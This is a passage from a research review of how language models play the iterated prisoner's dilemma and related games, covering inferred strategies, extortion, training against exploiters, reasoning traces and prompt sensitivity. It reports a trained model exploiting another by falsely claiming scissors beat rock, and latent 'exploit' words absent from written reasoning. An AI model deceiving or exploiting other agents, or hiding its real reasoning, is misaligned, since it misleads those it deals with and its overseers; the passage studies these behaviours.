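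Llama played grim trigger at every stopping probability, with at most two exceptions in 50 answers. Mentioning a stopping probability of even 1% changed its strategy from generous to completely unforgiving. The same addition to the prompt made GPT-4o more willing to cooperate after mutual defection, which it had never done in the baseline. A 1% chance of stopping barely changes the game, so both shifts are more likely reactions to the wording than to the incentives.

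The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are uncertain because the supplement's raw counts do not match its table of inferred strategies. At a 1% stopping probability, GPT-4o's cooperation rate after mutual defection is 34% in one and 82% in the other. Neither set falls steadily as the stopping probability rises, and both lead to the same classification for GPT-4o.

Gemini and GPT-5 adapted most sensibly to the stopping probability, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of the four values. Llama's strategy was a partner at all four, even though it ignored the size of the stopping probability, because grim trigger is an equilibrium at the standard payoffs up to a stopping probability of one half, the highest value in the experiment. Passing the equilibrium test at every value was therefore no evidence that Llama had taken the stopping probability into account.

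In another set of experiments, Pal and colleagues varied x, the number of points a player gave up by cooperating instead of defecting, whatever the other player did. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection earned each x. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator got 0 and the defector got 10 + x. The researchers tested every whole number from 0, where a player lost nothing by cooperating, to 10, where mutual cooperation earned no more than mutual defection.

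- Claude played Forgiver from x = 0 to x = 9 and changed to tit-for-tat only at 10.
- GPT-4o switched abruptly. It cooperated after mutual defection in 94% of answers at x = 1 and 10% at x = 2, a change from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger.
- Gemini's opening cooperation fell from 100% at x = 0 to 10% at x = 9.
- GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 100% to 48% over the same range.
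- Llama was erratic. Its cooperation after being exploited was 26% at x = 2, 60% at x = 3, 10% at x = 5 and 94% at x = 10, where cooperating no longer benefited the pair.

Claude's rigidity in sticking with Forgiver would leave it open to exploitation when x is high. A constant defector would alternate between 10 + x and x points against Forgiver, for an average of 5 + x. When x is above 5, that is more than the 10 points from mutual cooperation, even in an endless game. At x = 9, the defector would average 14 points a round and Claude 4.5. Grim trigger was a better strategy because it would still have protected cooperation at x = 9, but Claude did not switch to it.

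### Two rounds of memory

The researchers next described the last two rounds instead of only the last one, which requires 21 questions: one for the opening move, four for round 2 and sixteen for later rounds. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that partner strategies exist for every repeated prisoner's dilemma and every memory length, so the models could in principle have found one. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 found one, while Gemini and Llama produced strategies that were not equilibria.

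The extra round fixed Claude's weakness. Against an opponent that kept defecting, Claude now defected twice before trying cooperation again. A constant defector would earn 5, 1, 1 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.33 instead of 3. Claude would still forgive an opponent that defected only once, after a single round of punishment.

The same information made Llama much easier to exploit. It usually defected after being exploited in round 1, but from then on it tended to defect only when the opponent had exploited it twice in a row. Against a constant defector, it would settle into a cycle of two rounds of cooperation and one of defection. The defector would score 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.67, which is more than it would get by cooperating with Llama. Gemini's problem was again its suspicious opening, and this time it almost never returned to cooperation afterward.

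### Ten rounds of actual play

Pal and colleagues also had the models play one another, and copies of themselves, in ten-round games with the full history in the prompt. Each of the 15 pairings played one game. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it said the game would last ten rounds, every model except GPT-5 did the same. In all of its games, including the one against itself, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

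Claude and GPT-4o understand the incentives of a single round, even though they fail to defect in the last round of a repeated game. In a separate test, the researchers described a one-round game with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all 50 trials, while Gemini defected in 42 and Llama in none. The last round of a ten-round game has the same incentives, so Claude and GPT-4o must have been responding there to the history of mutual cooperation or to the description of the game as repeated.

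These games do little to confirm the inferred strategies. No player defected before round 10, so the games tested only the opening move and the response to mutual cooperation, on which the five models hardly differ. They give no evidence that Claude actually forgives a defection or that GPT-4o holds a grudge after one.

### Extortion

A model can limit its losses against a constant defector by defecting too. Extortionate strategies are harder to deal with. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can use a memory-1 strategy to force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the opponent does. They called these zero-determinant strategies. An extortioner uses one to make its own gain over the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain.

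For example, an extortioner that claims three times its opponent's gains at the standard payoffs can use these probabilities of cooperating:

- 11/13 after mutual cooperation
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the other player defected
- 7/26 after it defected and the other player cooperated
- 0 after mutual defection

The extortionate strategy earns 3.73 points a round against an unconditional cooperator, which earns 1.91. These scores are 2.73 and 0.91 above the 1 point each player would get from mutual defection, a ratio of three to one. The opponent cannot change this ratio, and cooperating less lowers both scores.

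The five baseline strategies can be matched against this extortioner with the same mathematics. The table gives the long-run averages in an endless game.

| | Extortioner's points per round | Model's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.91 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.83 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5 | 2.76 | 1.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of them lets the extortioner earn more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation, which is true of any partner strategy. But the model that gives in most also earns the most. GPT-4o's grim trigger keeps the extortioner from profiting, but it earns 0.64 points a round less than Claude. That refusal makes sense only if the extortioner might change its behaviour in response, and this one won't because it follows a script.

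Extortion has its own weaknesses. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) describes an experiment in which extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also notes that two extortioners who play each other earn only the payoff for mutual defection.

Affonso's 13 scripts included no extortioner, and one would have gained almost nothing from the small GPT-5 models that hardly ever cooperated in those games. The most direct test of exploitation on a language model used an opponent that learned how to exploit it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring moves more likely. One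 copy, the naive learner, saw only the previous round and was updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, also saw running totals of past outcomes and was updated only after five such games, so its training rewarded it for influencing what the naive learner would learn.

Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and earning 1 point a round each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and the naive learner earned 0.10. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that no extortionate strategy could earn as much as the shaper did in their game. An extortioner has to leave its victim more than the payoff for mutual defection, or the victim has no reason to comply. The naive learner earned far less than that payoff and would have done better by defecting in every round.

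The shaper did this by first cutting its own cooperation sharply, then holding it at a level that kept the other model cooperating, and then slowly withdrawing the rest. This approach worked about equally well on opponents that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. A learner that received a summary of past play but was trained without the shaper's schedule could not do the same, so the extra information alone did not explain the result.

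This kind of exploitation works on a model that keeps learning from its games, so it does not carry over directly to a model whose parameters stay fixed after release. The experiment also used one small model that answered with single letters. But in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained to take their opponent's learning into account also learned strategies close to Press and Dyson's.

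### Training models to resist exploitation

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to protect models from exploitation by making them stop cooperating. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from several families against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy for its own score. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out partly cooperative and drifted towards mutual defection.

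The researchers then tried Advantage Alignment. In reinforcement learning, a move's advantage is how much better it turned out than the player's usual result. Standard training makes moves with a high advantage for the player more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the other player's advantage from the current move by the player's own recent advantages. This produces a form of reciprocity without an explicit rule, because training favors moves that help the other player if the player has been doing well, and moves that hurt the other player if it has been doing badly.

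With this method, copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, earned 2.96 points a round playing each other in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. The trained model also cooperated with an opponent that always cooperated and, after losing the first round, defected against one that always defected.

A harder test came from Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players divide a pile of coins in each round. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. The players exchange messages and then simultaneously propose a split. Both do best over many rounds if they report their hands honestly and let the winner take the coins.

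Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its score against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. The Qwen model began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. One tactic was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single training run against GPT-5 Nano gave a similar result. They also trained a new exploiter against a fixed model that had learned by Advantage Alignment. This exploiter learned to cooperate instead, because cooperation was the best reply.

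The protection is incomplete. In Trust-and-Split, the aligned models scored 26.2 against trained defectors, which scored 30.0. Models trained only to maximise the joint score did much worse, scoring 17.5 to the defectors' 50.6. The aligned models also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output.

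Researchers also have no worst-case guarantee for a model that reads free-form messages. They can only keep training new exploiters and see whether one succeeds. For a memory-1 strategy, checking 32 opponents is enough to determine whether any opponent can profit by exploiting it.

### Isolated questions and long games

The calculations for Claude, GPT-4o and the others are exact, but they describe a player that remembers only one round and always answers as it did in the experiment. A model in a real game usually sees a longer history, which can change its answer. Claude always cooperated when told only that it had defected while its partner cooperated, but it always defected when also told that both had cooperated in the round before that. One round of history does not show whether the defection was unprovoked or a punishment, and that difference reversed Claude's answer.

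Even a change of wording can alter the inferred strategy. In the two-round experiment, the questions about round 2 described a single past outcome, as the baseline did, but called it "the first round" instead of "the previous round". After mutual defection, Llama cooperated in 100% of these answers, compared with 56% in the baseline, and Gemini cooperated in 8%, compared with 42%. Adding one sentence about the model's goal had even larger effects.

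A longer record can also change how a model reasons. Liu and colleagues describe Llama 4 Scout playing the Traveler's Dilemma, another game in which a player gains in the short run by undercutting a partner. With a short history, the model reasoned about the immediate risk of retaliation. With 80 rounds of history, it summarised the whole pattern and referred to tit-for-tat. In Fontana and colleagues' study, Llama 2 moved from full defection to full cooperation as its log grew, a reversal that a one-round question could not have revealed.

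A one-round question also gives the model no chance to work out who the opponent is. In the game against an unconditional cooperator in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the model's probability of defecting rose in round 14, after the model had identified the opponent. A memory-1 strategy cannot change in this way, because it responds to every round of mutual cooperation with the same probabilities.

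This may explain part of the contrast with Payne and Alloui-Cros, who gave their models the history of play and found Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's highly cooperative. Pal and colleagues point out that the response rates from those games summarise behaviour under many different histories and are not strategies as Pal and colleagues define them. The two studies also tested mostly different models, and GPT-4o's grim trigger would look highly cooperative in any game where the other player never defected.

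Asking about longer histories soon becomes impractical, because each extra round multiplies the number of possible histories by four. A full strategy for the tenth round would need 262,144 answers. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) avoids this by having models describe a strategy in words, which a model then converts into a Python program for matches of 1,000 rounds. Such a program can use the whole history, but it records the strategy a model recommends, which may differ from the one the model follows when it chooses each move itself.

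## Whether models recognise the opponent's pattern: reasoning traces and internal states

A model that cooperates with tit-for-tat may have worked out that its partner retaliates, or it may cooperate with anyone who has been cooperating. Its moves often fit both explanations, so some researchers have studied models' written reasoning and internal activity. The abilities in question are predicting the opponent's next move, naming the rule behind the moves, and choosing the best reply to that rule.

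A model can play well against an opponent, or predict its next move, without recognising its strategy. Against a random player, a model that defects in every round plays perfectly even if it never notices that the moves are random. During unbroken mutual cooperation, a model can predict the next move correctly without knowing whether its opponent is playing always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because all three play identically until someone defects.

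The table shows how much payoff the model gives up to find out. It gives the model's expected total at the standard payoffs when each round has a 70% chance of leading to another, the probability stated in the prompt for *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*.

| Model's plan | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 10 | 10 | 10 |
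| Defect once, then cooperate | 12 | 9.9 | 5 |
| Defect throughout | 16.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

A test defection lowers the model's score by only 0.1 points against tit-for-tat. Against grim trigger, it lowers the score by at least 2.7 points, and by 5 if the model then goes back to cooperating. If the opponent turns out to be an unconditional cooperator, the model can gain up to 6.7 points by defecting from then on.

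### Early models that predicted well and played badly

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the opponent's next move also knows the winning reply. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten rounds against simple scripted opponents. Some repeated one move or cycled through two or three. Others copied the model's last move or played the move that would have beaten it. The rest chose randomly, with a 70% chance of playing one particular move.

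GPT-4 consistently beat the constant scripts after about three rounds and improved steadily against the loops. It had at most a slight edge against the scripts that reacted to its moves. One of these, the copying script, is the rock-paper-scissors counterpart of tit-for-tat. It is easy to beat once a player recognises it, because a player who has just played rock can win by playing paper next. Against the script with a favourite move, all three models did about as well as guessing. A win scores 2 points and a tie 1, so guessing averages 1 point a round, while always countering the favourite averages 1.55. GPT-3.5 wrote out a three-move loop correctly but then concluded that its opponent had no particular pattern.

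Fan and colleagues found a different weakness in a one-round game where each player had two options. One option was better for the opponent whatever the model did, so the model could work out the opponent's move and then its own best reply. Asked directly for a move, GPT-4 chose the best reply at most 10% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random choice. When the researchers asked it to predict the opponent's move first, GPT-4 predicted correctly at least 95% of the time but still chose the best reply in only 60% to 75% of games. It always chose the best reply when they stated the opponent's move as a fact.

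GPT-4 could therefore choose the right reply when given a belief, but it did not reliably act on a belief it had formed itself. In the failures the researchers examined, the models either did not act on their prediction or changed it when choosing. So although GPT-4 played the best reply when Akata and colleagues told it its partner's pattern, it might not have done so if it had discovered the pattern itself.

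Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured the same gap over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against scripts that never changed their move. Llama 2 70B predicted the next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have fallen 0.05 points a round short of perfect play, but it fell 0.97 short, close to the 1-point shortfall of random play. Mixtral 8x7B predicted equally well and fell 0.54 short.

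Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to them "functional theory of mind". In the Llama 2 family, the versions tuned for chat predicted slightly worse than the untuned versions but played slightly better. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between predicting a partner's moves and continuing a sequence, which is what a language model learns to do in its original training. A model that has seen "rock" twenty times can predict another "rock" without using that prediction to choose its own move. High accuracy at predicting moves is therefore weak evidence that a model will play well.

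### Reading a belief sentence by sentence

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can look for the point at which a belief about the opponent forms. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* looked for this point in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a medium-sized open model. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, a 50/50 random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt described the opponent as fixed but did not give its rule, and it showed only the last ten rounds. It also included an instruction to think about what the opponent was likely to do, so the experiment does not show whether the model would have considered the opponent's behaviour unprompted.

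The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence, closed the reasoning there and asked the model which of five strategies the opponent was playing. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter, and used a separate question to measure its probability of defecting in the same way. These probabilities come from the model's final layer, so they describe the answer it was about to give, not a belief held in earlier layers. The list of answers also included strategies that the game prompt had not mentioned, so a model might pick tit-for-tat from the list without having considered it while choosing a move.

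The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after the full chain of thought.

| Opponent | Named correctly, before | Named correctly, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
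| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped against four opponents and halved the probability of the best move against tit-for-tat. Much of this comes from a general shift towards defection. Before reasoning, the model's probability of cooperating was between 66% and 73% against every opponent except grim trigger, for which it can't be calculated from the table because the best move changes during the game. After reasoning, it fell to 17% or less against the three unreactive opponents and 35% against tit-for-tat. A model that always defected would score perfectly against the unreactive opponents without recognising any of them. The higher figure for tit-for-tat suggests some recognition, but the model still defected most of the time against an opponent that would have rewarded cooperation.

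The low scores for naming grim trigger and tit-for-tat are partly due to ambiguous logs rather than errors of reasoning. If the model has defected for more than ten rounds against tit-for-tat, the log contains ten rounds of mutual defection. Always defect and a triggered grim trigger would produce the same log. A perfect reasoner with no reason to favour any of the three strategies would give each a probability of one third.

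The random player, by contrast, should have been easy to identify by elimination, because the other four rules allow no exceptions. If the model defects in all ten visible rounds, a 50/50 opponent looks like one of the other four only if it makes the same move ten times, which has a probability of about 0.2%. Yet even in rounds 21 to 30, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of only 39%. That is above the 20% expected by chance with five options, although the paper calls it below chance. It is still a clear failure of recognition, but it had little effect on the model's score because defecting is the best reply anyway.

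The model's belief that it faced tit-for-tat fell from an average of 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. The researchers attribute this to premature commitment, meaning that the model rarely reconsiders a wrong belief once it settles on one. The moves may also explain part of the change. The prompt contained recent moves but not the model's earlier reasoning, so a mistaken belief could carry over to the next round only through the model's past moves. Each time the model defected, tit-for-tat defected in return, which made it look more like a constant defector.

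One cooperative move would have tested that belief. The move loses a point against a constant defector, but against tit-for-tat it restores mutual cooperation, which yields an expected 7 points from then on, compared with 3.3 for continued mutual defection. A model in mutual defection needs to try cooperating, just as a model in mutual cooperation needs to try defecting, because repeating its last move gives it no new information.

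This model was much better at using what it recognised than the models in Fan and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different games. It usually identified both constant opponents and played the best reply to them. It struggled with tit-for-tat much as GPT-4 struggled with the copying script, and in both cases the opponent's moves depended on the model's own.

### Whether the belief causes the decision

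In most of the games, the model was more likely to choose the best move when it assigned a high probability to the correct opponent. This mattered most against tit-for-tat, where the model tended to cooperate if its belief was right and defect otherwise.

The timing also fits the idea that beliefs guide decisions. The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the chain of thought against always defect, 40% against always cooperate and 88% against tit-for-tat. The decision to cooperate or defect typically settled later, at 98%, whichever opponent the model faced. In round 14 of the game against always cooperate, the probability of defecting jumped within about five sentences of the belief settling.

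The researchers then tested whether changes in belief helped predict later changes in the decision, and the reverse. Belief was the better predictor for all five opponents, by the widest margin for the two constant ones. This suggests that belief tended to change first, but it doesn't show that belief caused the decision. The model's chains of thought usually reviewed the history, then identified the opponent, then compared payoffs, and this routine could produce the same order even if the model had already settled on its decision.

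The paper also reports that in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had held the right answer earlier in its chain of thought. In at least one case, the model reasoned its way out of the right answer. In round 10 of one game, its belief in tit-for-tat stayed near 100% from about sentence 50 to sentence 67, then collapsed when it reconsidered one of its own earlier defections. But the belief could swing between almost 0 and almost 100% within a single chain of thought, so the right answer could easily have led at some point by chance.

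The researchers' only intervention was to remove one sentence at a time and measure how much the model's predictions for the words of later sentences changed. They counted two sentences as causally linked if the change was at least eight times the average for sentences the same distance apart. For instance, deleting an early remark about the opponent's steady cooperation affected the later sentences in which the model identified the opponent. This is causal evidence that the model uses what it has already written when it continues the text. It does not show that a different belief would have led to a different move. To test that, the researchers would have to change the belief, for example by inserting a false statement about the opponent, and see whether the model's move changed.

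They also examined earlier layers with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in one layer would affect the model's output and lists the words that this activity favours. In a game against tit-for-tat, the list included "exploit" 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote it. In 74% of all rounds, the lens listed words about exploitation that never appeared in the written reasoning. Because the lens lists 20 candidates at every position in a long text, a word can appear without affecting the decision.

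Words about punishment appeared in 74% of text segments from games against the random player, about 70% against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and under 60% against the constant opponents. An unpredictable record of cooperation and defection explains these rates better than the paper's link to opponents that react to the model, because the rate was highest against the random player, which does not react. The researchers did not test whether suppressing these words inside the model changes its moves, but they suggest this as a next step.

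### What models write about their opponents

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected a written rationale for each of the 31,949 moves that language models made in their tournaments. They then used two other language models, a Gemini model and Claude 3 Haiku, to check each rationale in a random tenth of the set for a hypothesis about the opponent.

The two coders interpreted the question differently. Gemini coded 73.0% of the rationales as yes, and generally required an explicit claim about the opponent's strategy or type. Claude coded 85.5% as yes because it also counted simple reactions, such as cooperating because the opponent had just cooperated. They agreed on 86.6% of the rationales. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60, or moderate. The paper's methods section gives 0.79, but only 0.60 is consistent with the other figures.

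These percentages measure how often models discussed their opponents, not how often they were right. Payne and Alloui-Cros knew which script each model was facing, so the strategies the models named could be checked against the true ones, but the coding did not do this. In one of their examples, from a tournament with a 25% stopping probability, Gemini wrote after six rounds of mutual cooperation that its opponent was playing always cooperate or something like tit-for-tat, and it cooperated. Both rules were plausible and Gemini predicted the next move correctly, but the opponent was playing win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperating was sensible given what Gemini had seen, but constant defection from that point would have earned about 13.1 points in expectation, compared with 12 for cooperation.

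In another game, Gemini detected that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection, predicted a defection, and defected. Recognising the pattern made no difference to the move, because Gemini also determined that defecting would earn more whatever the opponent did.

Gemini and OpenAI's models both cooperated less often when they discussed the opponent in their rationales. In the tournaments with a 10% stopping probability, Gemini cooperated 83% of the time when it discussed the opponent and 94% of the time when it did not. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 86% and 100%. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that thinking about an opponent draws the models' attention to the risk of exploitation.

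Opening moves could be a simpler explanation for why some rationales don't discuss the opponent. In round 1 the model has no earlier moves to discuss, and these models usually opened with cooperation unless the game was likely to be very short. At a 10% stopping probability, about one move in ten is an opening move, and 8% of Gemini's rationales did not discuss the opponent. At 75%, three quarters of moves are opening moves, and 70% of its rationales did not discuss the opponent. Gemini may have left out the opponent because it had no moves to judge yet, whereas the researchers treat the omission in short games as strategic, because an opponent's character matters less when the game will soon end.

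Comparing only responses to defection avoids this problem because it excludes opening moves. After the opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated in 76.2% of cases when they discussed the opponent and in none when they did not, though only about 23 rationales fell into the second group. Gemini retaliated in 96.6% of cases when it discussed the opponent and 84.9% when it did not. More importantly, a model can hardly explain retaliation without mentioning the defection, and that mention can count as discussing the opponent. The association would therefore appear even if the model chose its move first and found a reason afterwards.

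Discussion of the opponent cannot explain why the OpenAI and Gemini models played so differently, because it appeared in similar shares of their rationales (75.3% for OpenAI and 76.6% for Gemini). The models differed more in how often they mentioned the length of the game, which Gemini did in 95% of rationales and OpenAI's models did in 76%.

### Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationale is the decision process. Unlike the models in Fontana and colleagues' games, the models they tested wrote their reasons before their moves, so the reasons could have influenced the moves. But the order doesn't show that they did, because a model may already favour a move before it starts writing, and the rationale may justify that preference.

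They also argue that the rationales varied systematically with the moves and the opponent's behaviour, which they would not expect from after-the-fact justifications. But a good after-the-fact justification would vary in the same way, because it has to fit the move and the situation.

The mistakes in the rationales are more persuasive evidence that the reasoning influenced the moves. In the tournament with a 75% stopping probability, Gemini almost always defected. In the one coded rationale where it mentioned the game's length and still cooperated, it had calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33. An OpenAI model cooperated after writing that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had defected in the previous round. If the models had chosen their moves from the true facts and added the reasons later, they would more likely have defected in both cases.

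Even so, two examples cannot establish a general rule, and cause and effect could be reversed. A model already inclined to cooperate might produce a false history that makes cooperation look reasonable. Researchers could separate these explanations by correcting only the mistake in the rationale and checking whether the move changes.

The sentence-by-sentence readings are better evidence that reasoning matters, at least for the DeepSeek model. Its likely move changed substantially between the start and end of its reasoning and typically settled only in the last few sentences, so it probably had not decided in advance. But the written reasoning can influence a move without fully explaining it, and it can also be wrong, as the model's change of direction against tit-for-tat shows.

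### Classifiers that recognise a model's strategy

Researchers also use "strategy recognition" for a separate task, in which a program observes a language model's moves and labels the strategy the model seems to be playing. Such a label doesn't show that the model recognises its opponent's strategy, because a model could play a recognisable tit-for-tat without identifying the pattern in its opponent's moves.

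Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained several classifiers on artificial games between players using always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift. In some of these games, the players departed from their rule 5% of the time. The best classifier on these noisy games, a neural network that processes moves in order, was about 94% accurate. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the games in which its confidence exceeded 90% for both players.

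Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was always cooperate (31.7%), and Mistral Large's was tit-for-tat (29.9%). The paper's conclusion describes Llama as often defaulting to always defect, which contradicts the paper's own results.

Huynh and colleagues also gave each game the label of every strategy that fitted it, so a game of unbroken cooperation could count towards always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. A large share of always-cooperate labels is therefore not evidence that a model would keep cooperating with a defector.

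The classifier had no label for grim trigger, the closest match for several models in other studies, including GPT-4o in Pal and colleagues' experiment. It had to give a grim-trigger player one of its four labels or a low confidence score. Win-stay, lose-shift is a likely substitute, because the two strategies look the same against an opponent that defects only once. Some of the models it labelled adaptive may therefore have been playing grim trigger.

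## How far the results depend on the set-up

A label such as "grim trigger" or "exploitative" is only useful if the model still behaves that way when the prompt is reworded. GPT-4 remained reluctant to forgive under most of the rewordings Akata and colleagues tried. Broader tests on newer models give less reason for confidence, because changing the layout or adding one sentence can change a model's behavior by more than the usual difference between two models.

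### The same game presented in different ways

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the four models that faced tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect also played copies of themselves. The researchers kept the rules fixed and varied three parts of the prompt:

- The persona told the model to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns and stay competitive. It came as a prose paragraph, a bullet list or a small table.
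- The description of the game used standard terms, moral terms (defecting became exploiting the other person for personal gain) or terms of risk.
- The history came as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate.

All three concern how the prompt presents the game. The researchers varied the agents' design, such as how many rounds each agent remembers, only in a separate simulation of a social network.

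The table shows changes in cooperation, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the average size of the change across the four scripts, and the second is the change in games against a copy.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose or bullets | 27.1 / 75.2 | 31.5 / 77.7 | 7.0 / 35.7 | 10.1 / 1.3 |
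| Persona: prose or table | 58.9 / 1.2 | 42.9 / 14.3 | 7.4 / 36.0 | 5.5 / 7.7 |
| Game: standard or moral terms | 11.7 / 19.3 | 5.8 / 0.8 | 2.5 / 9.0 | 1.6 / 2.2 |
| Game: standard or risk terms | 12.7 / 4.7 | 8.6 / 3.3 | 2.4 / 7.5 | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| History: largest difference | 5.2 / 6.2 | 11.4 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 13.8 | 1.9 / 1.0 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves when their persona was written in prose and 23.0% when it was written as a bullet list. That 75-point drop is larger than the 70-point gap between the least and most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Layout may not be the only cause, because the bullet list makes "staying competitive" a separate instruction, which may give it more weight than it has at the end of a longer sentence in the prose version.

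The average over four scripts doesn't show which opponent produced the change. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports the results against always cooperate separately. Against that opponent, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more when its persona was written as a table than when it was written as prose. Each defection against always cooperate earns 2 extra points, so the model must have cooperated in practically every round with the prose and defected in practically every round with the table. With bullet points, it cooperated in about 73% of rounds. Researchers using different persona formats could therefore correctly report opposite findings about whether GPT-5.2 exploits an unconditional cooperator.

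GPT-5.2 was also least cooperative with the table persona against the other three scripts. Switching to constant defection would lower average cooperation over these four opponents by about 58 percentage points for a grim trigger player and about 66 for a tit-for-tat player. The observed drop was 58.9, so the table persona seems to have turned GPT-5.2 from a reciprocating player into a near-constant defector. If so, GPT-5.2 gained 20 payoff points a game against always cooperate and lost about 16 against tit-for-tat.

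Yet with the same table persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97% of moves against a copy of itself. It must usually have cooperated in round 1 against the copy and defected in round 1 against the always-cooperate script, although neither game had any history at that point. The likely reason is how the prompt described the opponent. It described a script as following a fixed policy unknown to the model, and a copy as another model with the same prompt framing. A model could take "fixed" to mean that the opponent would not react, in which case defecting is right, but tit-for-tat is a fixed policy that does react.

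This complicates the paper's claim that interaction between models amplifies the effect of a persona. For three of the four models, the bullet list had a larger effect in games between copies than in games against scripts. But the prompt described copies and scripts differently, and in games between copies both players received the new persona at once. Cooperation also had less room to fall against the scripts. A reciprocating player cooperates with a constant defector only about once in ten rounds, so no persona can lower that rate by more than about ten percentage points.

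Cooperation differed even between two ordinary descriptions of the game. GPT-5.2 cooperated with a copy 19.3 percentage points more often under the moral description than under the standard one, so its rate under the standard one was at most 80.7%. In the persona experiment, the same prose persona produced 98.2% cooperation, although that prompt, like the standard description, named the prisoner's dilemma and called the moves Cooperate and Defect. One difference is that the standard description told the model to maximise its total points, while the persona prompt asked for "a reasonable action".

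### Which shifts could be chance

Testing many differences at once makes it likely that at least one will look significant by chance. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* therefore uses the Holm correction. Three persona formats give three pairs to compare. The smallest of the three p-values must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false positive across the three comparisons at 5% or less.

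The researchers applied the correction separately for each model, type of change and outcome. That makes 24 groups of tests, so about one group could contain a false positive even if none of the changes mattered. Chance cannot plausibly explain a drop of 75 points, but it is a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek's 1.3-point drop with the bullet list. That drop was statistically significant but amounts to 8 moves out of 600.

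The published tables include no such test for the averages over the scripts. These are averages of absolute changes, so random variation alone makes them larger than zero, and the smallest may reflect only that variation. The companion paper applies no correction to its tests.

### Counting unreadable answers as defections

The models had to answer in a structured format with a move and a short reason. If the program could not read an answer after one retry, it recorded a defection. Ye and colleagues call this a conservative choice that avoids discarding games. It is conservative when the claim is that models cooperate a lot, but if a persona format produces more unreadable answers, it biases the results toward finding that the format reduces cooperation.

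Counting unreadable answers as non-cooperation directly lowers the recorded cooperation rate. If a share f of answers is unreadable and the model cooperates in a share c of the rest, the recorded rate is c(1 − f). A model that cooperates in every readable answer but gives one unreadable answer in twenty would score 95%.

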